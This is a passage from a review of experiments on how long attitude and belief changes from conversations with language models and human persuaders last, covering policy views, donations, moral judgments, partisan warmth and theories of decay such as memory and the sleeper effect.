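The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

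The canvassers' result is weak evidence about deep canvassing, because they were typing arguments for assigned policies. The human persuaders' reports of their own approach are more relevant. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, at least immediately afterwards.

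### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all 4,055 people from the three policy experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 (69 percent) did. The median time since the conversation was ten months overall and about five months for people from the third experiment.

| Persuader | Effect straight after, in points | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Retention |
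|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

These percentages are retention in the strict sense because both sets of effects compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had a placebo. Both sets also cover the same conversations, so the fall cannot be due to easily persuaded people leaving before the second measurement.

The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4), but this does not show that its effects fade more slowly, because its initial effect was much larger. If the human persuaders had also kept 14 percent of their initial effect, about one point would have been left, which is well within their interval. The AI's retention is also imprecise, since dividing the ends of the interval for its remaining effect by its initial effect of 12.9 points gives a range of about 3 to 26 percent.

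The published figures also do not show whether the persuaded people moved back toward their original views or the placebo group moved toward the persuaded group's views. Over ten months, people in the placebo group could have heard many of the same arguments elsewhere.

Differential attrition is a bigger concern than usual because the remaining effect is so small. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human. The AI's advantage also remained when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated bounds for differential attrition. These checks support the 1.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders. They give weaker support to the AI's 1.9-point effect, which depends on the comparison with the placebo group and has an interval that starts only 0.4 points above zero.

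The follow-up has two other weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered it in advance, although they reused the statistical models they had registered for the immediate effects. Participants had held an average of about four conversations each, and some had discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. If someone had a placebo conversation in one experiment and heard arguments for a policy in a later one, the groups would look more alike at follow-up, and retention would look lower than it was.

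Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That is a good reason to think some of the change was real, but it does not show that all 12.9 points were, because the 11 points that disappeared could include polite answers as well as real changes that faded.

They also note that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, which could have made its effects fade faster, but they saw no sign of this. Because the AI's advantage over humans shrank so much, they think its influence in practice may depend on how often people talk to it.

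### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade participants to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had previously raised funds. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

People who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the comparison group (16.6 to 26.0), while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The AI group gave 14.7 pence more than the canvasser group (11.3 to 18.1).

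About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's advantage over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which rules out the survival of more than about a third of the original advantage. The evidence that the AI's effect had disappeared altogether is weaker, because the comparison group had only 341 people in the original experiment.

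The result is not directly comparable with how long an attitude lasts, because participants were making a new decision with new money, and those who had already given may have felt they had done their share. Although the effect faded, the first donations had still been made.

### The shape of the decline

The one-month and ten-month results allow a rough check on how persuasion fades. The simplest assumption is that people lose the same proportion of the remaining effect every month. If 39 percent survives each month, the middle of the range from 36 to 42, then the share left after ten months is

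0.39^10 ≈ 0.00008

or about 0.01 percent. Of the 12.9 points that the AI gained at first, about a thousandth of a point would remain. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points, or about 14 percent.

The exact timing of the survey does not explain the gap. At this rate, only 0.9 percent of the effect, or about 0.1 points, would be left after five months, which is still below the bottom of the AI's interval.

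If the effect shrank at a constant monthly rate, 82 percent of it would have to remain after the first month to leave 14 percent after ten months. That is about twice the share that the earlier British experiments found.

The power curve from the research on television advertising, (1 + t)^(−d), fits better. With d = 0.274, it passes through 39 percent at 30 days.

| Time since conversation | Constant monthly loss | Power curve | Measured |
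|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 80% | 57% | |
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 36–42% |
| 2 months | 15% | 32% | |
| 5 months | 0.9% | 25% | |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 21% | 14% (about 3 to 26%) |

The power curve's prediction for ten months is somewhat higher than the estimate but within the estimate's margin of error. The curve that Hill and colleagues fitted to presidential advertising falls much faster, leaving 12 percent of the initial effect after one month and 3 percent after ten.

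Alternatively, part of the effect may never fade. Suppose that 14 percent is permanent and the rest shrinks each month to 29 percent of what it was the month before. This also gives 39 percent after one month and 14 percent after ten. After that, the effect would stay at 14 percent, whereas under the power curve it would keep shrinking slowly. Two measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in both the loss is fast at first and slow later.

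This pattern is only probable, because the two measurements come from different studies. The one-month figures are for GPT-4o, while the later figure combines several newer models. The first study covered hundreds of issues, and the second covered ten that debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. The studies also differed in their participants, instructions to the models and comparison groups. If the newer conversations had kept 82 percent of their effect after a month, their results would fit a constant rate of loss.

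Surveying the same people several times would avoid this problem. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), from the University of Waterloo, surveyed people 1, 7 and 18 weeks after conversations with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the changes in attitude were still present after one week, which fits either column of the table.

### Repeated conversations

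People who use a language model regularly could hear its arguments again before the earlier effect has faded. Small effects can build up this way, as they did in the model of a six-week advertising campaign. If each weekly conversation moved a person by 10 points, each effect faded along the power curve above, and the remaining effects added up, the total would be about 25 points immediately after the fourth conversation.

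The real total would probably be lower, because later conversations would repeat familiar arguments and people would have less room to move on the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues did not design their experiments to measure this. Most participants had several conversations, but each one within an experiment was about a different issue. The researchers list the effects of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

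Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, describe a study in which 770 Italian adults talked with a language model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model and the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and one from the French company Mistral. Every conversation had ten turns, and the website encouraged people to challenge what the model wrote.

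After each conversation, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that participants' answers were stable from week to week, typically changing by about 10 points. People who began strongly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less convinced. Reports of opinion change varied more, and many fell between 60 and 90. People who trusted language models more tended to report more change. The researchers conclude that participants stayed close to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to the AI's arguments.

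This is weak evidence against accumulation because the models were not instructed to move people towards a particular position. Their hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. A model could criticise someone's reasons for worrying about climate change while agreeing that they should worry. Participants could then move in different directions, or find better reasons for a conclusion and become surer of it.

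The questions would also have made it hard to detect attitude change that built up over several conversations. The researchers did not ask people to rate a fixed claim before the first conversation and again after each one. Someone could remain fully convinced of their initial arguments while adopting a more extreme position. It is also unclear how to combine the answers about opinion change. A person who answers 50 every week may have changed their mind a little more each time or described the same change four times.

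Carrillo and colleagues tested the stability of people's answers by comparing them with randomly shuffled ones. The test shows that people answered similarly from one week to the next, but it does not rule out a gradual shift, since a group that moved slowly in one direction would also give similar answers from week to week.

Everyone in the study talked to a model that scrutinised their arguments, so there was no placebo group to show how opinions would have changed without that scrutiny. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 after checking the data. Those who found the conversations annoying or unconvincing may have been the most likely to leave. The study therefore cannot support the word "only" in the second paper's title. It identifies people who said they had changed their minds more, but does not show that a model trying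 to persuade the others would have failed.

To measure whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one persuasive conversation, several, or a placebo, all about the same claim. Everyone's last conversation would need to be in the same week, so that the groups had the same amount of time to forget. A survey immediately afterwards would test this, and another some months later would show whether repetition also made the effects last longer.

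## Conversations with language models about moral judgments and opposing groups

In the experiments so far, conversations with language models shifted both people's moral judgments and their warmth towards the other political party within minutes, even though such attitudes seem more settled than views on policy. Much of the change in moral judgments remained after two weeks, but the change in warmth had nearly disappeared after one.

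### Judging other people's wrongdoing

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* a larger shift two weeks after the conversation than immediately after it. Persuasion sometimes grows with time, but this experiment is weak evidence of this.

The researchers recruited 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated them from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the person talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about a neutral subject, such as cats and dogs.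 Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight scenarios again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

| Average rating | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
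| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings in the top two rows kept moving in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but neither of these later movements was significant.

The claim that the effect grew relies partly on a "persuasion index", which is the change in a rating divided by the original rating. If the chatbot had argued about a scenario, a change in the direction it had argued for counted as positive. Otherwise, a rise counted as positive and a fall as negative. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, the index rose from 0.087 to 0.158 for persuasive chats and from −0.020 to 0.030 for neutral chats. The increase for neutral chats was therefore about 70 percent as large as the increase for persuasive ones. The difference between the two kinds of chat rose only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the later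 figure has an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25.

The index can also show an effect when no one has been persuaded. Suppose someone would usually rate one act 6.5 and another 3.5, but on the day happens to rate them 7 and 3. Two weeks later the ratings are back to 6.5 and 3.5, a drift that statisticians call regression to the mean. If the chatbot had argued about both acts, both changes would count as successes, and the index would average 0.12. If it had argued about neither, the fall would cancel part of the rise, and the index would average 0.05. People can remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so most of the drift will appear at follow-up, where it looks like a growing effect.

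Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the scenarios the chatbot had argued about with neutral ones whose ratings had started on the same side of the midpoint. On this fairer comparison, the immediate effect remained in both directions. Over the next two weeks, ratings stayed about the same where the chatbot had argued for leniency, but ratings of the neutral scenarios that had started high fell significantly (p = .005). This narrowed the gap between them, so the effect was shrinking, although the researchers took the result to mean that the persuasion had lasted. They do not report whether any effect remained at two weeks on this comparison.

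The researchers also excluded two people from every analysis of the index because their scores were more than two standard deviations from the mean. In a group of 53, ordinary variation would put two or three people beyond that limit. The difference at follow-up was only just significant (p = .043), so the exclusions could have determined whether it reached significance. The researchers do not report the result with those two people included.

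Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The persuasive chats had a small effect on these ratings at first, but it had disappeared at two weeks (p = .62). The researchers note that they had told the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment. Still, a lasting change in someone's values would probably affect both.

### Moral rules and consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people reason about moral dilemmas in general. Deontologists judge an act by whether it obeys moral rules, and utilitarians judge it by how much it adds to overall well-being. The two views conflict when breaking a rule would do a lot of good. For example, a strict deontologist would refuse to torture a prisoner even if doing so would reveal a bomb in time to save hundreds of people, but a utilitarian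 would probably agree to it.

One answer of this kind is ambiguous, because a person who accepts the torture may care about the hundreds of lives or may just not mind torture. The researchers therefore used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act brings a large benefit and ten in which a similar act brings much less, as if the torture would only recover a stolen bicycle. Both moral outlooks reject the act when the benefit is small. A method called process dissociation turns the answers into two scores:

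utilitarian score U = share of low-benefit acts rejected − share of high-benefit acts rejected

deontological score D = share of high-benefit acts rejected ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how much the size of the benefit changes a person's answers, and D measures how often the person rejects harm when the benefit does not decide the answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit acts and four of the ten high-benefit ones has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8.

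In the first experiment, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned as either a deontologist or a utilitarian, and then answered it again. They had about 50 exchanges each, far more than in most policy conversations. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again. The table gives their scores in standard deviations.

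| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

This experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the two groups can only be compared with each other. After subtracting the small differences at baseline, 57 percent of the deontological shift and 83 percent of the utilitarian shift remained at two weeks.

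Lyu and colleagues concluded that the utilitarian shift was stable while the deontological one partly faded. After the conversation, the deontological score fell by 0.23 among people who had talked to the deontological chatbot (p = .017), and the utilitarian score fell by 0.16 among people who had talked to the utilitarian one (p = .116). Only the first drop was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two drops differed from each other. The test statistics imply intervals of about 0.04 to 0.42 for the deontological drop and −0.04 to 0.36 for the utilitarian one, which largely overlap.

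The researchers do not report a test of the difference between the two losses, which they would need to show that one shift fades faster. A rough calculation from their figures gives a difference of 0.07, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.34, so there is no good evidence that the two shifts fade at different rates. The gap in retention looks larger partly because the deontological score also drifted upwards among people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot.

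The researchers think that participants internalised the chatbots' arguments. Politeness towards a chatbot does seem unlikely to explain answers that people gave alone two weeks later. However, participants were answering the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed one by one, so they may have remembered a verdict about each case without adopting a principle. People can adopt a verdict without its reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice against sacrificing one person to save five influenced people's judgments even when ChatGPT gave no argument for it. Using new dilemmas at follow-up would help to show whether participants had internalised the arguments or remembered the verdicts.

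A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the shift spread to other questions. A comparison group answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations relative to this group. People with higher deontological scores were less willing to support new policies as different as abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that these people had become warier of endorsing any change that might break a moral rule. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores, but this increase had no detectable effect on support for the policies.

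These policy results are indirect effects, meaning the chatbot's influence on policy views through the moral score. Estimating them requires assuming that nothing else affects both the score and the policy views, which random assignment to a chatbot does not guarantee. Participants answered the policy questions in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether any change in their policy views lasted.

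### Warmth towards the other party

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked Americans to chat with a bot that represented a typical supporter of the other party. In the last of their five experiments, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes either asking a "Republican" bot about environmental policy or debating cats and dogs with another bot. The researchers instructed the Republican bot to talk casually, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other person's views and be willing to admit where its own side was wrong.

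Immediately after the conversation, people who talked to the Republican bot felt 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval about 7.9 to 11.6). One week later, the difference was 1.03 points (−0.41 to 2.47). About 11 percent of the initial effect therefore remained, and probably no more than a quarter.

Dropout does not explain the loss. About 84 percent of participants returned (82 percent of those who had talked to the Republican bot and 85 percent of the others). Weighting for dropout changed the later effect only slightly, to 1.10 points.

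Many Democrats rated their warmth at or near zero a week later, which makes an analysis of averages less reliable, so the researchers also compared people's ranks. By this measure, a statistically significant 21 percent of the effect remained (p = .009). They had preregistered a rank test, though not this exact version. When they added the one-week follow-up of an earlier experiment, the combined effect was 0.12 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.23). But the earlier experiment had no baseline survey, so the combined figure does not adjust for how people felt beforehand. In the last experiment, that adjustment cuts the effect from 0.11 to 0.05, which suggests that the group with the Republican bot was slightly warmer from the start. A very small effect probably lasted the week.

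Lira Luttges and colleagues write that the remaining warmth was concentrated among the most extreme partisans, for whom the later effect was significant. This claim has the same weakness as the one about deontological and utilitarian shifts, because their registered test of whether the effect depended on extremity was not significant (p = .11).

Santoro and Broockman's conversations between real partisans also increased warmth, and that gain had disappeared by their follow-up three months later. The bot experiment suggests that most of such a loss can happen in the first week. One untested explanation is that people who have just talked to an agreeable Republican bot may think of it when they rate Republicans, but may be thinking of politicians in the news again a week later. Gains in warmth towards other groups seem to fade more slowly. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, about 43 percent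 of the gain in warmth towards transgender people remained after a week.

The bots also corrected some false beliefs. In an earlier experiment in the series, 500 partisans estimated what the other side thought about environmental issues, and a ten-minute chat made their estimates 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. These corrections could have lasted longer than the warmer feelings, since the fact-checks and debunking dialogues changed beliefs for weeks, but no follow-up measured them.

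In another experiment, brief warmth was enough to affect an immediate decision. Participants had to choose between a three-minute conversation with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes of writing about their own death. Among those who had talked to a bot that supported the other party, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about pets.

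### Being willing to be wrong

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* studied intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be mistaken, rather than a moral judgment or a feeling about a group. Psychologists usually treat intellectual humility as a stable trait, so trying to change it is a demanding test of whether a short conversation can have lasting effects. The estimated effect did not shrink over two weeks.

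The dialogue with GPT-4.1 lasted about 12 minutes. Participants first explained intellectual humility in their own words, then applied it to scenarios, and finally came up with their own examples. The comparison group spent the same time talking about healthcare, pets or firefighters. The researchers measured intellectual humility by averaging people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with six statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong."

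| Average humility score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 5.88 | 6.14 | 6.02 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.90 | 5.98 | 5.86 |

People who had the reflective dialogue lost almost half of their gain, but scores in the comparison group fell by the same amount, so the difference between the groups was equivalent to about 3 points on a 0–100 scale at both measurements.

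The bigger problem is that the dialogue came close to teaching people the answers. The model had instructions to cover three ideas: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views and revising beliefs when the evidence is strong. The six statements cover the same ideas. Unlike the comparison group, people in the dialogue group had just spent 12 minutes hearing that these are good qualities when they were asked whether they had them, so they could easily tell which answers the researchers hoped for.

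A demand effect of this kind might also last. Participants who discussed a tax policy may later forget which side the model took, but the flattering answer to a question about open-mindedness is obvious whenever the question appears, and a lesson on the subject probably makes it more obvious. The effect's lasting two weeks is therefore weaker evidence against polite answers than it would be in most other studies.

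The researchers cite evidence that social desirability does not unduly distort answers to such questionnaires, but that evidence does not come from people who had just received a lesson on humility. A more convincing test would present people with evidence against something they believe and record whether they change their minds. According to the article, there are hardly any good behavioural measures of general humility, because politeness, curiosity or a dislike of conflict can produce the same behaviour.

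### What a two-week follow-up can support

The power curve that roughly fits the British policy conversations has 57 percent of the effect remaining after one week and 48 percent after two. Much less of the change in warmth towards the other party remained than this curve predicts. For the moral dilemmas, 57 and 83 percent of the effect remained, which is above the curve. But these estimates are imprecise and the conversations were much longer, so it is too early to say that changes in moral judgments last longer than changes in policy views.

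Retention at two weeks is also a poor guide to later retention. Under the constant monthly loss, 64 percent of the attitude change would remain after two weeks, compared with 48 percent under the power curve, but almost none would remain after ten months. A study that stops at two weeks cannot show which pattern the change follows.

The two experiments on moral judgment with follow-up surveys ended at 14 and 16 days, and Teng and colleagues call for follow-ups lasting months or years. The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues replicated the immediate shift with a proper comparison group but included no follow-up survey. The evidence supports only the claim that people who discuss a particular moral dilemma at length with a language model may still judge that dilemma differently two weeks later. To show that their values had changed, researchers would need to test them again after several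 months on dilemmas they had never discussed with the model.

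## Why some changes last and others fade

Some persuasive conversations with language models have had much longer-lasting effects than others. About 11 percent of the effect on warmth towards the other party remained after a week, about 40 percent of the effect on policy attitudes after a month, and apparently most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs after two months. Persuasion research offers several explanations for such differences, but few of the experiments set out to test them, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once.

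### Effortful thinking

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking through a message's arguments, including comparing them with what one already knows and looking for objections. According to the model, people who are able and motivated to do this change their attitudes when the arguments are good. People who are distracted or uninterested rely on cues instead, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Change that comes from thinking through the arguments should last longer, because the person has connected the new attitude to other things they know. Someone who only trusted the speaker has few other reasons to keep the new attitude.

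A conversation seems like a good way to make people think, since they have to reply. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes conversations more persuasive than written messages. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration in one experiment (1,862 people) and on political topics in schools in another (1,819 people). Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions to help people find their own reasons to change. The comparison groups read or chatted about board games.

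Most versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the direct conversation did no better than the generic message. The motivational interview often did worst, although the researchers had expected it to do best. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points.

Argyle and colleagues did not survey people again later, so their results concern the size of the change and not how long it lasts. They do weaken the argument that a conversation must have lasting effects because it makes people think harder. Either six short turns produced little extra thinking, or the extra thinking did not persuade. (The conversations in the British policy experiments did beat written messages, but they were longer.)

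Corbett and Tangen's experiment on psychology misconceptions comes closer to testing retention. People found the dialogue more engaging than the textbook-style passage, but their beliefs moved back toward the misconceptions by about as much after the dialogue as after the passage.

The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues allows another test. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people little time to examine each claim, so its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. Instead, an estimated 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans'. But these estimates are too uncertain to rule out faster fading. The AI's remaining effect was 1.5 points larger than the humans'. If that gap is accurate, the AI kept a smaller share only if the humans' remaining effect was at least about 2 points, which is just above the top of its confidence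 interval. But the gap could be as small as 0.5 points, and then a remaining human effect of 0.7 points would be enough. The follow-up is therefore moderate evidence against the prediction.

It is also unclear how closely people scrutinized the AI's claims. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its immediate effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may have added to the effect, that more claims may have raised the chance that one would appeal to the person, or that people may have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation would be persuasion by cue, which should fade quickly, and most of the AI's effect did disappear.

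Older laboratory studies support the model more directly, because having people write out their reactions to a message often made the attitude change last. Santoro and Broockman also correctly predicted that conversations about a perfect day would have short-lived effects, partly because those conversations did not make people think hard about politics.

### New information and passing considerations

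People often answer a survey question by drawing on whatever considerations come to mind, and a conversation can temporarily change which ones do. Suppose someone's support for a policy is the average of ten considerations, which comes to 40 on the 0–100 scale. A conversation adds five new considerations, each scoring 80, and the average rises to 53. A month later the person can think of only one of the five, and the average falls to 44. Just over a quarter of the change remains, even though the person has not rejected any of the arguments.

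When a belief rests on one particular claim, a conversation that shows the claim is false should have a lasting effect. The person has lost a reason for the belief and does not have to keep the whole rebuttal in mind. Effects that depend on warm feelings or reminders should fade.

The most and least lasting changes fit this prediction. Debunking dialogues worked only when they included evidence, and the reduction in belief seemed to last for two months. A friendly chat with a bot from the other party gave people a pleasant example to think of, and most of the added warmth faded within a week.

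The distinction between facts and feelings does not explain some other results. The AI in the British experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its effect still shrank by 86 percent. This may be because a fact about a policy is only one consideration among many, as in the example above. But that does not explain why the fact-checks, which targeted single claims, also lost much of their effect within weeks.

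Deep canvassing is also hard to classify. A story about one transgender person does not refute anything, yet its effect was detectable at three months. Perhaps many voters knew so little about transgender people that one story made up a large part of their knowledge. Without a measure of what people knew beforehand, though, this explanation could fit almost any result. In the British experiments, the AI's immediate advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4), but that is not evidence about how long the change lasts.

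A follow-up survey could show why an attitude change faded by asking people separately whether they still accept the particular fact from the conversation and what they think of the policy. If they remember and accept the fact but have returned to their old attitude, other considerations have outweighed it. If they no longer accept the fact either, the change faded because they forgot it or went back to disbelieving it.

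### Memory

The effect of a conversation may fade because people forget what they heard. If so, it should fade quickly at first and more slowly later, as memories usually do, and reminders should restore it.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas in five experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They studied "inoculation", which warns people about misleading messages and shows them in advance how to recognise or answer such messages. They therefore measured resistance to persuasion by misinformation. After eight or nine days, some participants received a booster, such as a repeat of the original material. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

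| Inoculation | Straight after | 8–9 days | 29 days, no booster | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about common manipulation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional manipulation | 0.30 | | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

About 52 percent of the text's effect remained after eight days and 38 percent after 29. If the effect had kept shrinking at the rate of the first eight days, only 9 percent would have been left by then. The effects of policy conversations seemed to follow a similar pattern.

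Maertens and colleagues also quizzed people on the original material. Memory of it predicted resistance to misinformation better than people's motivation to defend themselves did. This is a correlation, and attentive people may both remember more and judge messages better. The boosters are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them at random.

In the video experiment, one booster reminded people how to spot emotional manipulation, another repeated the original video, and a third only warned them about the threat of misinformation. The paper says the reminder preserved 100 percent of the original effect, compared with 78 percent without a booster. But the group differences it reports imply about 145 percent for the reminder, because the effect rose from 0.44 points on the study's scale at first to 0.64 at 29 days. Less forgetting alone cannot make an effect grow. The reminder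 taught the skill again about three weeks before the final survey, so it was partly a new treatment.

The quiz results also complicate the explanation, because better memory of the material, at least as the quiz measured it, was not enough to strengthen the effect. Repeating the video raised quiz scores by 0.66 points and the reminder raised them by 0.54, but the repeated video barely improved people's ability to spot manipulation at 29 days (0.36, against 0.34 without a booster).

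Forgetting probably contributes to decay, but it does not easily explain why some conversations have more lasting effects than others. People are unlikely to remember 37 claims for ten months, yet there is no sign that the AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders who made far fewer claims. People can also keep an attitude after forgetting the reasons for it. To measure the role of memory, researchers would need to test at follow-up what people remember from the conversation, and give some of them a reminder that contains no new argument.

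### Opposing messages, friends and parties

After a conversation, people return to the friends, news and political parties that helped form their earlier views. A changed attitude should last longer if few people around them argue against it.

Attitude change may fade when people can fall back on party loyalty, and elections provide some support for this. The effects of early campaign contact faded before general elections, when voters could rely on party labels. In the Philadelphia primary, where they could not, the effects seemed mostly to last, though the later estimate was not statistically significant. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* similarly reports that warnings about fake news helped briefly before partisan bias returned. Argyle and colleagues also cite research by Coppock and others that found small but durable effects from political information when it came without strong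 signals about which group had sent it.

An opposing message reduces retention only if it moves the persuaded people back further than it moves the comparison group. This could happen if the persuaded people have more room to move, or if their friends notice the change and argue with them. The attack ad in Miami did not reduce retention, because it moved both groups about equally. The effects of deep canvassing on attitudes to immigrants also survived a hostile election campaign.

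Retention can also fall when other people agree with the persuasive message, because the comparison group may come to agree with it too. Change in the comparison group probably accounted for most of the apparent fading in the experiment on psychology misconceptions. Over two months, the persuaded people moved back only 6 of the 37 points they had shifted, as one would expect on a subject where hardly anyone promotes the misconceptions. Retention should therefore be high on issues that people hear little about from either side.

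This would help explain why newspaper op-eds had effects after a month and general-election messages did not. But the issues also differ in how firmly people hold their views and how much they already know. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear opposing arguments, supporting arguments or neither in the weeks after the same conversation. The test with the Miami ad came closest, but everyone in it saw an ad, and only once.

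### When persuasion grows with time

The sleeper effect is a delayed increase in persuasion that can occur when people hear a convincing message together with a reason to distrust it. For example, a reader might find an article persuasive but discount it after learning that a lobbyist wrote it. Weeks later, the reader recalls the arguments without thinking of the lobbyist and finds them more convincing than when they discounted the article.

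The idea that a message can become more persuasive over time comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, in which an army propaganda film had a larger effect on opinions after nine weeks than after five days. Later experiments showed that people could often still name a message's untrustworthy source if asked, but they seemed to stop connecting it with the message.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the sleeper effect notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 sets of data from 24 reports to find out when it occurs. On average, the first follow-up survey came 18 days after the message.

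| What people received | Average change in agreement over time, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with distrusted messages rose slightly, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. On average, the effect of a distrusted message therefore stayed about the same, while agreement with credible sources declined. Kumkale and Albarracín call this a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, persuasion increases by more than any change in the comparison group.

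Agreement rose more when the arguments were strong and the reason for distrust was strong enough to suppress their effect at first. It also rose more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after hearing the arguments. In one experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues, agreement rose by 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations when the reason came afterwards and fell by 0.08 when it came first.

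Part of the link between a small initial effect and later growth may be a statistical artefact, because both calculations use the first survey after the message. If chance lowers measured agreement in that survey, the initial effect looks smaller and the later rise looks larger. The groups that had a reason for distrust averaged only 27 people, so chance could matter a good deal.

Albarracín (2017) argues that the traditional account is incomplete, because a trusted speaker with weak arguments may also have little influence at first and more later, once people forget how weak the arguments were.

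The sleeper effect is unlikely to explain lasting change after conversations with language models. Some participants knew that they were talking to an AI, which might have made them suspicious, but they knew this before they heard the arguments, and the sleeper effect depends on people learning the reason for distrust afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so there may be little distrust to wear off. The sleeper effect also does not explain the apparent growth in attitude change in Teng and colleagues' experiment on moral judgments, since a fairer comparison did not support that growth.

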